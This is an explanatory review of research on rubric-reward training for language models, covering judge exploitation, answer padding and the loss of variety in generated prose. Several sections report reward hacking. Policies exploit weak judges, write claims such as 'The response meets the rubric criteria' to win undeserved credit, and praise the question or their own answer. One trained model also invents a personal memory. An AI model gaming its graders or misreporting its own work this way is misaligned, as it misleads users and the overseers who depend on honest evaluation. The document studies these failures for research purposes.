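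Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the policy's apparent progress was false. Part of the rise is arithmetic, because the rate is a share of new credits and also grows when genuine improvements become rare. But quality did stop improving. The panel's reward for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3%, then fell to 27.7%. When the researchers repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to the smallest model.

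The strong judge was much harder to exploit. The exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend, and the HealthBench score held at about 32%.

Altogether the four runs produced 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence on why each had happened, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into three kinds of error:

- *Partial credit for a compound criterion* (36.0%). A criterion about the basil might require advice to water it and an explanation of how wilting works, and the judge credits an answer that only gives the advice.
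- *Treating something implied as stated* (34.6%). The criterion requires the answer to say that the plant will recover, and the judge infers this from a cheerful tone.
- *Imprecise matching* (29.4%). The criterion requires a mention of root rot, and the judge accepts a remark about healthy roots.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. All three types of error favor an answer that touches on many subjects over one that covers a few properly. A sentence that only comes close to a required point can earn as much credit as one that makes it.

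The self-internalization gap, which closes as the policy learns to write without the rubric as it would with it, differed between the runs in the same way. It kept closing until the last checkpoint under both strong judges, but stalled or reversed partway through training under both weak ones. Longer answers can't explain this pattern, since length grew more under the weak judges. The policy also had plenty of room to improve by anticipating rubrics. When the untrained model was shown the medical rubric, it received a reward of 0.75 from the panel, about twice the highest reward the weak-judge run reached without the rubric.

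Training with a better judge made the policy's answers more like answers written with the rubric available, which helps only if the rubric describes a good answer.

### What the rubric missed

Mahmoud and colleagues tested that condition by comparing answers from before and after the strong-judge medical run. When the three panel models had the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

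| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were more complete but worse on every other quality, most of all conciseness. Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model. In the weak-judge runs, the overall rating dropped about twice as much or more. The trained model came closest to matching the untrained model in the science run with the strong judge, where it won 37.6% of comparisons.

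The researchers trace the damage to the make-up of the rubrics. They graded answers to 500 medical prompts before and after training and broke the results down by what each criterion checks:

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
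| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| A constraint on what to leave out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Over the same training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Because prompts differ in difficulty, the researchers only compared answers to the same prompt, across eight checkpoints. Answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44). For absence-based criteria, both correlations were close to zero.

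Longer answers contained more false claims, but the researchers' figures suggest that this was because the policy made more claims overall, not because it had become less truthful. Meeting more presence-based criteria had almost no correlation (−0.01) with the error rate per claim. The additional errors are still bad for someone reading medical advice, since a wrong dose is just as harmful in an answer with forty claims as in a shorter one.

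Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a policy can collect presence-based points, without improving an answer, by appending boilerplate disclaimers or adopting verbose, heavily formatted prose. The evidence for the disclaimers is good. Satisfaction of the disclaimer criteria rose by 35 points, more than any other category, yet the judges without a rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. It looks as though the policy learned to say "consult a doctor" where the phrase added nothing. The evidence about formatting is much weaker. Style criteria rose by less than 6 points and were only slightly related to length (0.11), and many of them concern plain language rather than layout. The researchers did not count headings or bullets, so these runs don't support the common complaint that rubric training fills answers with them.

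The same policy did less harm on HealthBench prompts. Its answers grew from 2,067 characters to 3,444, and their overall rating without a rubric fell from 4.64 to 4.41. Excluding ties, most of the judges preferred the untrained model on 57% of prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weaker effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But those rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the policy wasn't trained on them and the judges hadn't seen them. The difference must come from the prompts. HealthBench consists of conversations, and perhaps the policy had less room to expand when someone had described a particular problem.

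### Answers written for the judge

Besides covering the criteria, some rubric-trained models add claims that they have done so. In early experiments, He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions. The model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving it undeserved credit.

In one of their examples, a teacher asks for five number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruit or vegetables. The model tells a joke about a carrot, then adds in parentheses that the joke mentions the number 5, incorporates a vegetable and meets the counting requirement. It does this for all five jokes, then describes how the set satisfies the request, revises one joke and prints the whole set again. The teacher has no use for these additions, but the notes correspond closely to what the judge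 had to check.

He and colleagues responded by adding two criteria to every rubric. The response must be clean, without "weird artifacts" such as long self-evaluations, and complete, without a last sentence that breaks off. They also trained their judge on verdicts from human experts. They report that the new criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, though they give examples and no counts. With the criteria added, the model wrote the jokes without commentary.

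In *OPD Before RL*, researchers at Meta and New York University prepared small models for rubric training on science questions in two ways. One model copied complete answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric, while the other wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Both then trained with the same rubric rewards and judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of answers from the model that had copied and 1.7% from the other. One flagged answer, to a physics question that called for a derivation, stated that a derivation was present and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." It received full marks. When the researchers told the judge to give no credit for such statements, the copying model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other's fell only from 0.894 to 0.889.

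This is the most extreme case of writing to the rubric that anyone has measured, but rubric rewards alone did not produce it. The teacher had been told to maximize the rubric score. It had also been told not to mention the rubric, but that evidently did not prevent the habit, which the student probably picked up from the teacher's answers. Rubric training then made the habit much more common. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximize the score in another run, the model began writing outlines that earned credit without supplying the content. Other developers have also reported self-praise, including those of Rubicon, a model trained on rubrics partly to make its prose less mechanical. Shan and Shao list parroting rubric keywords as a form of reward hacking, but they present their catalog as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding.

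### Does the reward cause the padding?

Mahmoud and colleagues call their link between presence-based criteria and padding correlational. Their policies met more of these criteria and wrote longer answers over the same period, but the researchers did not vary the criteria to test whether length changed too. A later experiment in *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a causal test because it used the same policy and rubric collection but changed the reward.

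They treat the usual rubric reward as a measure of recall, a term from information retrieval for the share of wanted items that a search finds. Nothing in it lowers the score of an answer that also contains a great deal nobody wanted. So they added a measure of precision. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards headings and greetings. A unit counts toward precision if it is factually correct and contributes enough to meeting the rubric's criteria. When several sentences address the same criterion they share the credit for it, so repetition doesn't pay. The new reward combines the two measures:

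$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P+R}$$

$P$ is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, $R$ is the ordinary rubric reward, and $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With $\beta=1$, an answer gets 0.33 if it covers 90% of the rubric but only 20% of its units are necessary and correct.

According to a judge that was not given the rubric, the policy trained on the ordinary reward beat its untrained version in only 10.6% of comparisons on medical prompts, while the policy trained on the combined reward won 68.0%. On HealthBench, switching to the combined reward raised the win rate from 22.1% to 74.1%. The answers covered about as much of the rubric and were less than half as long. The policy, prompts and rubrics were the same under both rewards, so the ordinary reward must have caused most of the damage.

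The result also complicates the argument, because a sentence counts as necessary only if it serves one of the rubric's criteria. The combined reward therefore ties an answer's contents to the rubric more tightly than the ordinary one does, yet judges who couldn't see the rubric liked its answers. The rubric's content was evidently worth including. Repetition, errors and material that served no criterion had spoiled the answers. Ryu and colleagues have good evidence that ordinary rubric rewards cause padding. Their experiment is weaker evidence that rubric-shaped answers are bad, at least for medical questions, where a complete list of facts is often most of what the reader needs.

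### Seeds, judges and sameness

Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per configuration, and reinforcement learning results can vary with the random seed. Later work makes it unlikely that their result was due to chance. Ryu and colleagues got an even more lopsided result from their own run. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, averaged over three seeds, judges from two model families that were shown no rubric also preferred the untrained model in medical consultations.

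Every judge in these comparisons is a language model, which is a harder problem. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts and found that they agreed about as well as human graders do on similar tasks. But they checked only individual criteria in answers from older models, and nobody asked the experts which of two whole answers they preferred. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the exploitation that the panel found in the strong-judge runs may be ordinary disagreement between judges of similar quality.

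The judging without a rubric was not neutral either. The judges did not see the rubric, but they were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a response that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes almost exactly the fault that the researchers expected to find. Ryu and colleagues used the same instructions for their main comparison, although they also checked that their improved model still won under different ones. Readers who like thorough answers might have favored the untrained model by much less.

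Results on other benchmarks are less negative. In the chat experiment by Xia and colleagues, the model trained on ordinary rubric rewards declined late in training on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness, but its average over the last third of training was still 67.4, against 61.8 for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues also trained control models on clean rubric rewards, with no planted bonus. On WritingBench, which tests many kinds of writing, these models scored 4.4 and 4.1, a small drop from 4.5 before training. The claim that rubric training makes a model worse than it was before training has good support for small models answering medical questions and much less elsewhere.

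None of these experiments measured whether the trained model's answers had become more like one another. The nearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who found that hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step reduced overclaiming, and say it also promotes more variety among sampled answers. If so, training on the full rubric leaves answers more alike than training on part of it, though not necessarily more alike than they were before training. The figures on disclaimers also suggest that answers became more alike. Where a rubric called for a disclaimer, the untrained model supplied one about a quarter of the time and the trained model about 60% of the time, so a regular user would see one far more often. The researchers could have used the answers they already had to check whether the disclaimers had the same wording and appeared in the same place each time.

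## The case that rubrics can remove formulaic prose

The medical rubrics behind these results mostly list what an answer should include. But a developer can also write criteria that penalize stock phrases or describe the voice an answer should have. Some researchers therefore see rubrics as one of the better tools against formulaic prose.

Proponents of rubrics contrast them with the usual reward model, a neural network that learns from pairs of answers which ones people preferred and then gives any new answer a single score. If those people tended to prefer long answers with headings, the network learns that preference too, and nobody can find it among the weights and remove it. A rubric is ordinary text. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, argue that developers can read and edit its criteria, whereas a trained reward model is a black box. When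 the policy learns a shortcut, developers can also describe it in a new criterion and continue training.

### Rubicon

The most ambitious attempt came in August 2025, when Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group and Zhejiang University in China released *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They assembled more than 10,000 rubrics, some written by people, some by language models, and some by both together. Some rubrics cover a whole type of task and others a single prompt. Each criterion has a weight and a scale that describes each level, so an answer can partly meet it.

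The policy was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and the researchers named the trained version Rubicon-preview. They used only about 5,000 training prompts. Before training, they had the model answer candidate prompts and kept those with middling scores, because the model had little left to learn from prompts with very high scores, and those with very low scores were more likely to be faulty.

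Huang and colleagues considered a weighted sum too simple a reward. In their reward, failing a critical criterion can cancel the credit for all the others, and improving on a criterion earns less once the score is high. Both changes make it harder for a policy to collect reward by overdoing one thing.

Creative writing and strict instruction-following conflicted during training, which the researchers call the seesaw effect. A model trained only on creativity and empathy rubrics lost about 6 points on each of the instruction-following tests IFEval and Collie. A model trained only on instruction-following rubrics lost 2.2 points on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence. Training on all the rubrics at once often lowered overall performance, so the researchers taught instruction-following first and creative tasks afterward. The trade-off suggests that a rubric full of easily checked requirements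 may make prose less expressive, even if every requirement is reasonable.

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | Stories | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | Many kinds of writing | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Judgemark V2 | Judging other models' writing | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 | Emotional intelligence | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | 83.6 | 81.7 |
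| Collie | Writing under constraints | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| IFScale | Following many instructions at once | 54.7 | 60.8 |
| **Average** | | 65.3 | 70.5 |

On average, Rubicon-preview did better than DeepSeek-V3, a model more than twenty times its size, which scored 68.1. But Rubicon-preview's largest gain was on a test of judging writing rather than producing it, and without that test its average gain falls from 5.2 points to 3.9. Language models score both writing tests against written criteria, which probably favors a model trained on rubrics. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings and say the benchmarks did not consistently reflect them, but they don't report the ratings.

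### Two shortcuts and a filter

Early in training, the policy learned to exploit particular criteria. Huang and colleagues examined the answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into recurring patterns, and built a filter that targets two of them. In one, the policy opened by praising the user's question. In the other, it praised its own answer, for example in a closing note about how well structured the answer was. Their general rubric for creative and empathetic tasks scores an answer partly on its emotional connection with the user, so a judge could easily have mistaken a compliment for that connection.

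The filter is a set of instructions for a language model, which isolates the answer's first sentence, checks whether it praises the question, and then scans the rest for praise of the answer itself. If the model finds either, the answer gets no reward, however good it is otherwise. Under GRPO, an answer with no reward among several decent ones has a strongly negative advantage, so both habits should disappear quickly. The researchers report that the filter prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they don't report how often the two habits appeared before or after.

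The filter also defines opening praise narrowly, as praise of the question, so "You've clearly thought hard about this" would probably pass. Developers could extend the definition to cover praise of the user, and people who favor rubrics would call this flexibility the main advantage of using them. But someone has to notice each new habit before writing a rule against it.

A rule against one habit can encourage another. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used similar rules for its model Kimi K2, according to the model's 2025 technical report. Answers must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, or explain why they are good answers. The rubrics also discourage disclaimers and hedging and favor a single clear recommendation, so the developers warn that they may reward a confident tone when the question is ambiguous. Asked about the basil, a model might give a firm diagnosis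 when "it's probably thirsty, but check the roots" would be more honest.

### A story about a mountain

Huang and colleagues say that Rubicon's prose is less formulaic, and support this mainly with sample answers. For some of the samples they used a style rubric called "Plain Narrative". The judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on three broad criteria: voice, ideas and language. Under this rubric, a good answer has short, plain sentences, physical details and restrained emotion, and any wisdom in it comes from experience, without lecturing. Answers must also avoid clichés and generic statements about life, and the judge must treat any hint of artificiality as a significant failure.

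One prompt asks, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The untrained model replies that it has no personal experiences, suggests a few kinds of moments and invites the user to share a story. The trained model describes a solo trek through the Swiss Alps in the first person. This is less like a stock chatbot reply, but it gives the user an invented memory instead of an honest answer.

By the rubric's standards, however, the story is poor. The model has replaced the formula of a chatbot with that of inspirational travel writing. The story has some physical detail, such as boots crunching on frozen gravel and fingers going numb inside thick gloves. But the narrator's body is "a symphony of ache", and the snowflakes dance "like tiny stars". The mountain is "not a challenge to conquer, but a companion", one of three sentences built on the same contrast. The emotion isn't restrained,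 the sentences aren't plain, and the story ends with a lesson about "the wild, untamed spirit that lives in all of us", the kind of generic statement about life that the rubric forbids.

A second sample, in Chinese, comes much closer. In response to a prompt about whether its parents spoiled it, the model wrote a story about a father who carries his feverish child through the rain to a clinic and, years later, hands over a pair of crookedly knitted socks. The details are specific and the father says little. Still, the story is titled "Father's Back", and many Chinese readers know Zhu Ziqing's 1925 essay about watching his father from behind, which is often taught in schools.

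Huang and colleagues don't report the judge's scores for these stories, so it is unclear whether the judge failed to detect the clichés. It may have detected them and still scored the mountain story above the others in its group, which is enough for GRPO to reinforce that story.

Another pair of samples shows that rubric training left a formulaic plot in place. The models from before and after training each had to begin a story about a lighthouse keeper who finds a message in a bottle. Both named the keeper Elias, put a serpent on the wax seal and had the message warn him about the light.

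### Answers that got shorter

The case that rubrics can remove padding is stronger. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy nearly tripled the length of its answers, but answers became shorter in two projects from 2026.

The first, *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026), grouped physicians' criteria from HealthBench by meaning and reduced them to 29 general ones. For each prompt, a language model selects the relevant criteria, about a dozen on average, and all of them count equally. Training on this reward shortened the model's final answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364. Training on the physicians' own rubrics shortened them to 425, and training on five fixed criteria shortened them to 601.

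One of the 29 criteria is that an answer should not be long, redundant or verbose. When the selector picks it, it counts as much as completeness, whereas conciseness had the lowest weight in the basil example. The policy's instructions during training also included the selected criteria. The tasks probably helped too, since many involve clinical records, where additions are often errors. In one example, the user wants a few lines about a child's ear infection reformatted as a standard clinical note. The original model adds possible examination findings, such as a bulging eardrum, along with advice on painkillers and a list of warning signs. The trained model puts only the reported facts under the four standard headings, which is formulaic but is the format the user asked for.

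Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues caution that a shorter answer can still exploit a rubric, for example through templated phrasing or excessive disclaimers, and recommend reading the outputs for repetition. One criterion on their own list is open to such exploitation because it gives credit for suggesting that the user consult a healthcare provider. That suggestion is much like the disclaimers that spread through the answers of Mahmoud and colleagues' policy.

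The second project offers weaker evidence. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 321 instruction-following prompts with rubrics written by experts. On 81 other prompts, the average answer shrank by 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733, while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. But these figures come from the best of ten checkpoints, which the researchers chose using the same 81 prompts. Answer length showed no trend over the full training run. When a different judge scored newly generated answers, the rubric score rose by 0.023, a gain small enough to be chance. Scores improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and the answers still failed some criteria about content.

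A criterion against verbosity also works only if the judge can recognize verbosity. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash, the judge from their training run, on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with reference labels. It identified 70% of the overly brief answers but only 14% of the verbose ones. If other judges perform similarly, many verbose answers will receive credit for being concise.

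### Written criteria against a learned score

Xie and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, compared written criteria with reward models more directly. They began with pairs of answers that people had compared. For each pair, a language model wrote criteria that might explain the preference, and a judge used those criteria to pick an answer. If the judge didn't pick the answer people preferred, the model revised the criteria and tried again, up to ten times.

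This produces many near-duplicates, which distort a reward. Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026), in *Writer-R1*, point out that a requirement missing from a rubric earns nothing directly, while a requirement that appears twice gets extra weight. Xie and colleagues deal with duplicates by representing the meaning of each criterion as a vector and choosing a set with a high coding rate:

$$C=\frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2|R|}E^{\top}E\right)$$

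The columns of $E$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria in the set, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much imprecision to tolerate. The rate is high when the vectors point in many different directions. The vector for a second criterion about clear wording points almost the same way as the first, so adding it raises the rate very little or even lowers it. After 70 pairs, further criteria no longer helped. The researchers organized the remaining criteria, about 60, under five headings.

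A judge using these criteria then chose between answers to real user prompts, and Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the choices with DPO. They tested the result on Arena-Hard, with and without style control, a statistical adjustment for the effects of length and formatting:

| Source of the training preferences | Win rate | Win rate with style control |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 51.3% | 42.8% |
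| Skywork, a trained reward model | 55.1% | 50.3% |
| Checklist feedback | 54.6% | 48.4% |
| Judge with the learned rubrics | 54.2% | 57.0% |

Skywork produced the best result until the adjustment, so some of its advantage probably came from style. The model trained with learned rubrics did better after the adjustment, which Xie and colleagues attribute to criteria such as clarity and conciseness. Written criteria alone are not enough, since checklist feedback also uses them and its win rate fell by 6.2 points.

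The comparison isn't fully controlled. The researchers took the figures for the other methods from the checklist paper, and different judges chose the training answers, so the criteria may not explain the whole difference. The learned rubrics' length-corrected score on AlpacaEval was only slightly higher than Skywork's, at 42.2% to 41.5%. The experiment also used fixed pairs of answers, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

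### Adding criteria one at a time

The best evidence on creative writing comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), in which Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Microsoft Research trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories using 13 criteria. They added one criterion every 100 training steps, starting with following the prompt and having a coherent plot, and ending with narrative voice and originality. Each new criterion got half of the total weight, and the earlier ones shared the other half equally. Originality, added last, therefore had a weight of 1/2, and each of the other twelve had 1/24.

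The judge, a frozen copy of the untrained model, compares eight stories two at a time on each criterion instead of giving them absolute scores. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. As the policy improves, each story has to beat better stories.

Motwani and colleagues chose the interval of 100 steps after training models on one criterion at a time. Performance on the criterion improved throughout the 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. The models eventually satisfied even sensible criteria, such as plot coherence and character development, at the expense of the story.

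Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time and found it more interesting and original 66.1% of the time. Training on a fixed rubric made the prose more repetitive, raising the original model's score on a measure of repeated word sequences from 11.5 to 13.6. Training on the curriculum, which uses criteria differently, lowered it to 7.5.

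The originality criterion probably contributed little. It applied only to the last 100 of 1,300 steps, and three runs with the criteria in random order did at least as well on FictionBench, a story-writing test. Comparing stories in pairs seems to have mattered more. A model trained with pairwise comparison and the whole rubric from the start won 69.6% of its FictionBench matches against the original model, close to the full method's 73.9%. When stories were scored separately, the model trained with gradually added criteria won 55.7%, slightly less than the 57.5% for the model trained with a fixed rubric. Language models judged these matches, and the annotators never compared the curriculum with the fixed rubric.

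### Can a judge recognize originality?

Human readers agree to some extent about which stories are better. Motwani and colleagues' annotators all preferred the same story in 70.8% of comparisons, whereas coin flips would match in 25%. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures are for overall quality, and agreement about originality alone may be lower.

A model judge has another weakness, because its preferences may come from the same kind of training as the policy's. In the curriculum experiment, the judge was the original policy. A model that tends to write "a testament to" may not flag the phrase as a cliché. Both the original Qwen model and Rubicon used the phrase in their sample stories about someone packing a suitcase.

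But even a judge with excellent taste would need to know what else the model writes. Someone who reads fifty stories about a lighthouse keeper named Elias will object to the name, but a single story gives no reason to. A judge that scores each story separately can't see the repetition, and pairwise comparison helps only if the competing stories use different names. The judge therefore has to look for signs of originality within a story, and a policy can learn to produce those signs. Under Motwani and colleagues' criterion, a story should have fresh ideas, unusual images or unexpected developments, and an ending that leaves the reader curious. Rubicon's lighthouse story would probably satisfy the last requirement, even though it closes with an ending familiar to readers of ghost stories, in which a flickering light might be a signal or a warning and the sea is listening.

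In one variation, Motwani and colleagues rewarded difference without using a judge to measure it. They gave a bonus to stories whose internal representation in the model was unlike those of the other stories for the same prompt. The score on one writing benchmark rose slightly, from 80.9 to 82.2, but the win rate on FictionBench fell from 73.9% to 60.0%. The bonus also compares stories only within a single prompt, so it would not stop the model from using the same plot twist for every prompt.

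## The case that the sameness comes from other stages of training

The original Qwen model named its lighthouse keeper Elias before Rubicon's rubric training began, so the name can't have come from the rubrics. A third group of researchers thinks that much of the formulaic writing in language models also predates the use of rubrics, and that rubric-trained models mostly inherit it. Testing this requires comparing a model's answers before and after each stage of training.

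### Templates older than rubrics

Before rubric rewards spread, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) found in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* that models repeat sequences of parts of speech more than human writers do. "A tender and funny portrait of grief" and "a tense and stylish study of greed" share few words but follow one such template. The study found that 76% of the templates in the models' writing also appeared in pretraining data, the large text collection from which a model first learns, compared with 35% of the templates in human writing. Later fine-tuning did not remove the templates.

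*Do LLMs Write Like Humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) compared the grammar and rhetoric of human texts with texts that Llama 3 and GPT-4o models wrote from the same prompts. The models' writing differed systematically from people's, and it differed more after instruction tuning than before. Pretraining therefore can't explain all of the difference, but these models came out before rubric rewards were common. The Llama results are better evidence because OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it trained GPT-4o.

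In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that models from different developers often give nearly the same answer to open-ended requests that have many good answers. Developers mostly write their own rubrics, so the similarity more likely comes from something the models share, such as overlapping web text or training on one another's output.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

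Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage of training. The developers had taken one base model, with seven billion parameters, along three paths:

- *Think* learned to reason at length before answering. It began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, supplied its roughly 2.3 million examples. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
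- *Instruct* answers directly. It started from the fine-tuned Think model and then imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models, before going through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- *RL-Zero* skipped the first two stages. The developers applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model, in six versions with different kinds of reward.

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models on 15 tasks, from summaries and mathematics to stories and contested moral questions. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. Their main measure converts each answer into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning and averages the distance between all pairs of answers:

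$$D=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is 16, and $D$ is zero if all the answers mean the same thing. A second measure, the Vendi score, turns the same similarities into an effective number of different answers, from 1 to 16. A third counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with an adjustment for length. The fourth uses a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers contradict each other.

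The table gives the change in $D$ at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| **Diversity left at the end** | 38% | 34% |

Think lost variety when it learned to imitate two teachers. Instruct started with that loss, and training on broader examples then restored a median of 40% of the lost variety across tasks. DPO removed much of what Instruct had regained. Both models ended with nearly the same variety, so the choice of examples affected when they lost it more than how much they kept.

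RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but it also learned much less. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of grade-school math problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and judges liked its stories no better than the base model's.

Variety in wording and variety in meaning sometimes moved in opposite directions. For story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. This can happen when a model phrases one idea in many ways. For example, "time is a river that carries us" and "like a stream, the years sweep everyone along" express the same idea but share almost no words. Part of the rise may also be due to repetition in the base model's output. The researchers sampled every model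 at a low randomness setting, where base models tend to repeat themselves, and repetition lowers the word-sequence score.

This is a reason for caution about the story experiment by Motwani and colleagues. After training with a rubric curriculum, the model repeated word sequences less often, but it could still have been telling the same few stories.

Some loss of variety is welcome, since there are more ways to be wrong than right. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On one programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from the models giving fewer wrong answers. In mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on the instruction-following test IFEval, 83% did. Stories have no correct answer, but a model judge preferred those from the finished Think and Instruct models to the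 base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone reading a single story would therefore be better off with the trained models, and would have to read several to notice the lost variety.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the sameness. Making Think answer immediately lowered its accuracy on hard problems but restored almost no variety, with a small exception for stories.

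Olmo 3 shows that a model can lose most of its variety without being trained on a rubric. It is weaker evidence of what a rubric would do next, because its reinforcement learning mostly rewarded answers that a program could check. That stage reduced diversity only mildly on average, but on the grade-school math problems Instruct lost 37% of the base model's diversity in that stage as it settled on one way of solving them. The loss also depended on the kind of reward. RL-Zero kept 99% of its diversity when trained on instruction-following and 88% when trained on code, where an answer either runs correctly or fails.

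### A river, a thief and a sandwich

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness further back, to pretraining. They took 100 of Jiang and colleagues' open-ended prompts and sampled 50 answers to each from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another family with published intermediate models. After supervised fine-tuning, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 for most prompts, on a scale where 1 means identical. DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. The ranking of prompts by how similar their answers were also changed little from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. The prompts were already known to produce similar answers, so these figures overstate how similar the answers to ordinary requests are.

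In the samples that Fortier and colleagues print, the answers contain more bold type and other formatting after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, but the ideas are much the same as before. Users who complain about headings and bold type may therefore be noticing the effects of a different stage of training from users who complain about stale ideas.

Fine-tuning may create the early similarity, or it may bring out answers the base model already tends to give. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics they planned to test: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. When they then asked for metaphors on those topics, the model clearly favored one metaphor for each topic except hope, such as a river for time.

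Next, the researchers added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples to see whether the model would adopt it. When they added the metaphor the model already used most, it appeared in 48% to 92% of new answers. A metaphor that had ranked sixth appeared in only 1% to 12%. The researchers also tried food metaphors, which the model had never used for these topics. One training example compared time to a sandwich made in the morning and eaten at noon, but the model kept writing about rivers.

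Fortier and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. In their own follow-up, the model learned the implausible time metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times among the examples. Their experiment shows only that a base model's preferences are hard to shift with one example. Commercial fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples, many of them written by the same few models, so a stock phrase could easily appear in thousands.

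The most persuasive test involved no fine-tuning. The researchers prompted three base models to complete the sentence "time is a ...". With only that prompt, Llama's answers included images as odd as a rubber band and a worm. The researchers then added "Sure! Happy to help." before the same request, so that it looked like the start of an assistant's reply. With this addition, Llama's answer was a river 87% of the time, Olmo 3's was a thief 85% of the time, and Qwen3's was a thief 76% of the time. For metaphors about language, the most common answer from all three was a bridge.

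This helps reconcile the two studies. Karouzos and colleagues found the base model much more varied than its successors. It is more varied because it can continue a text in the style of many different writers. One of those writers is a helpful assistant with conventional taste, and fine-tuning seems to make the model write as that assistant nearly all the time.

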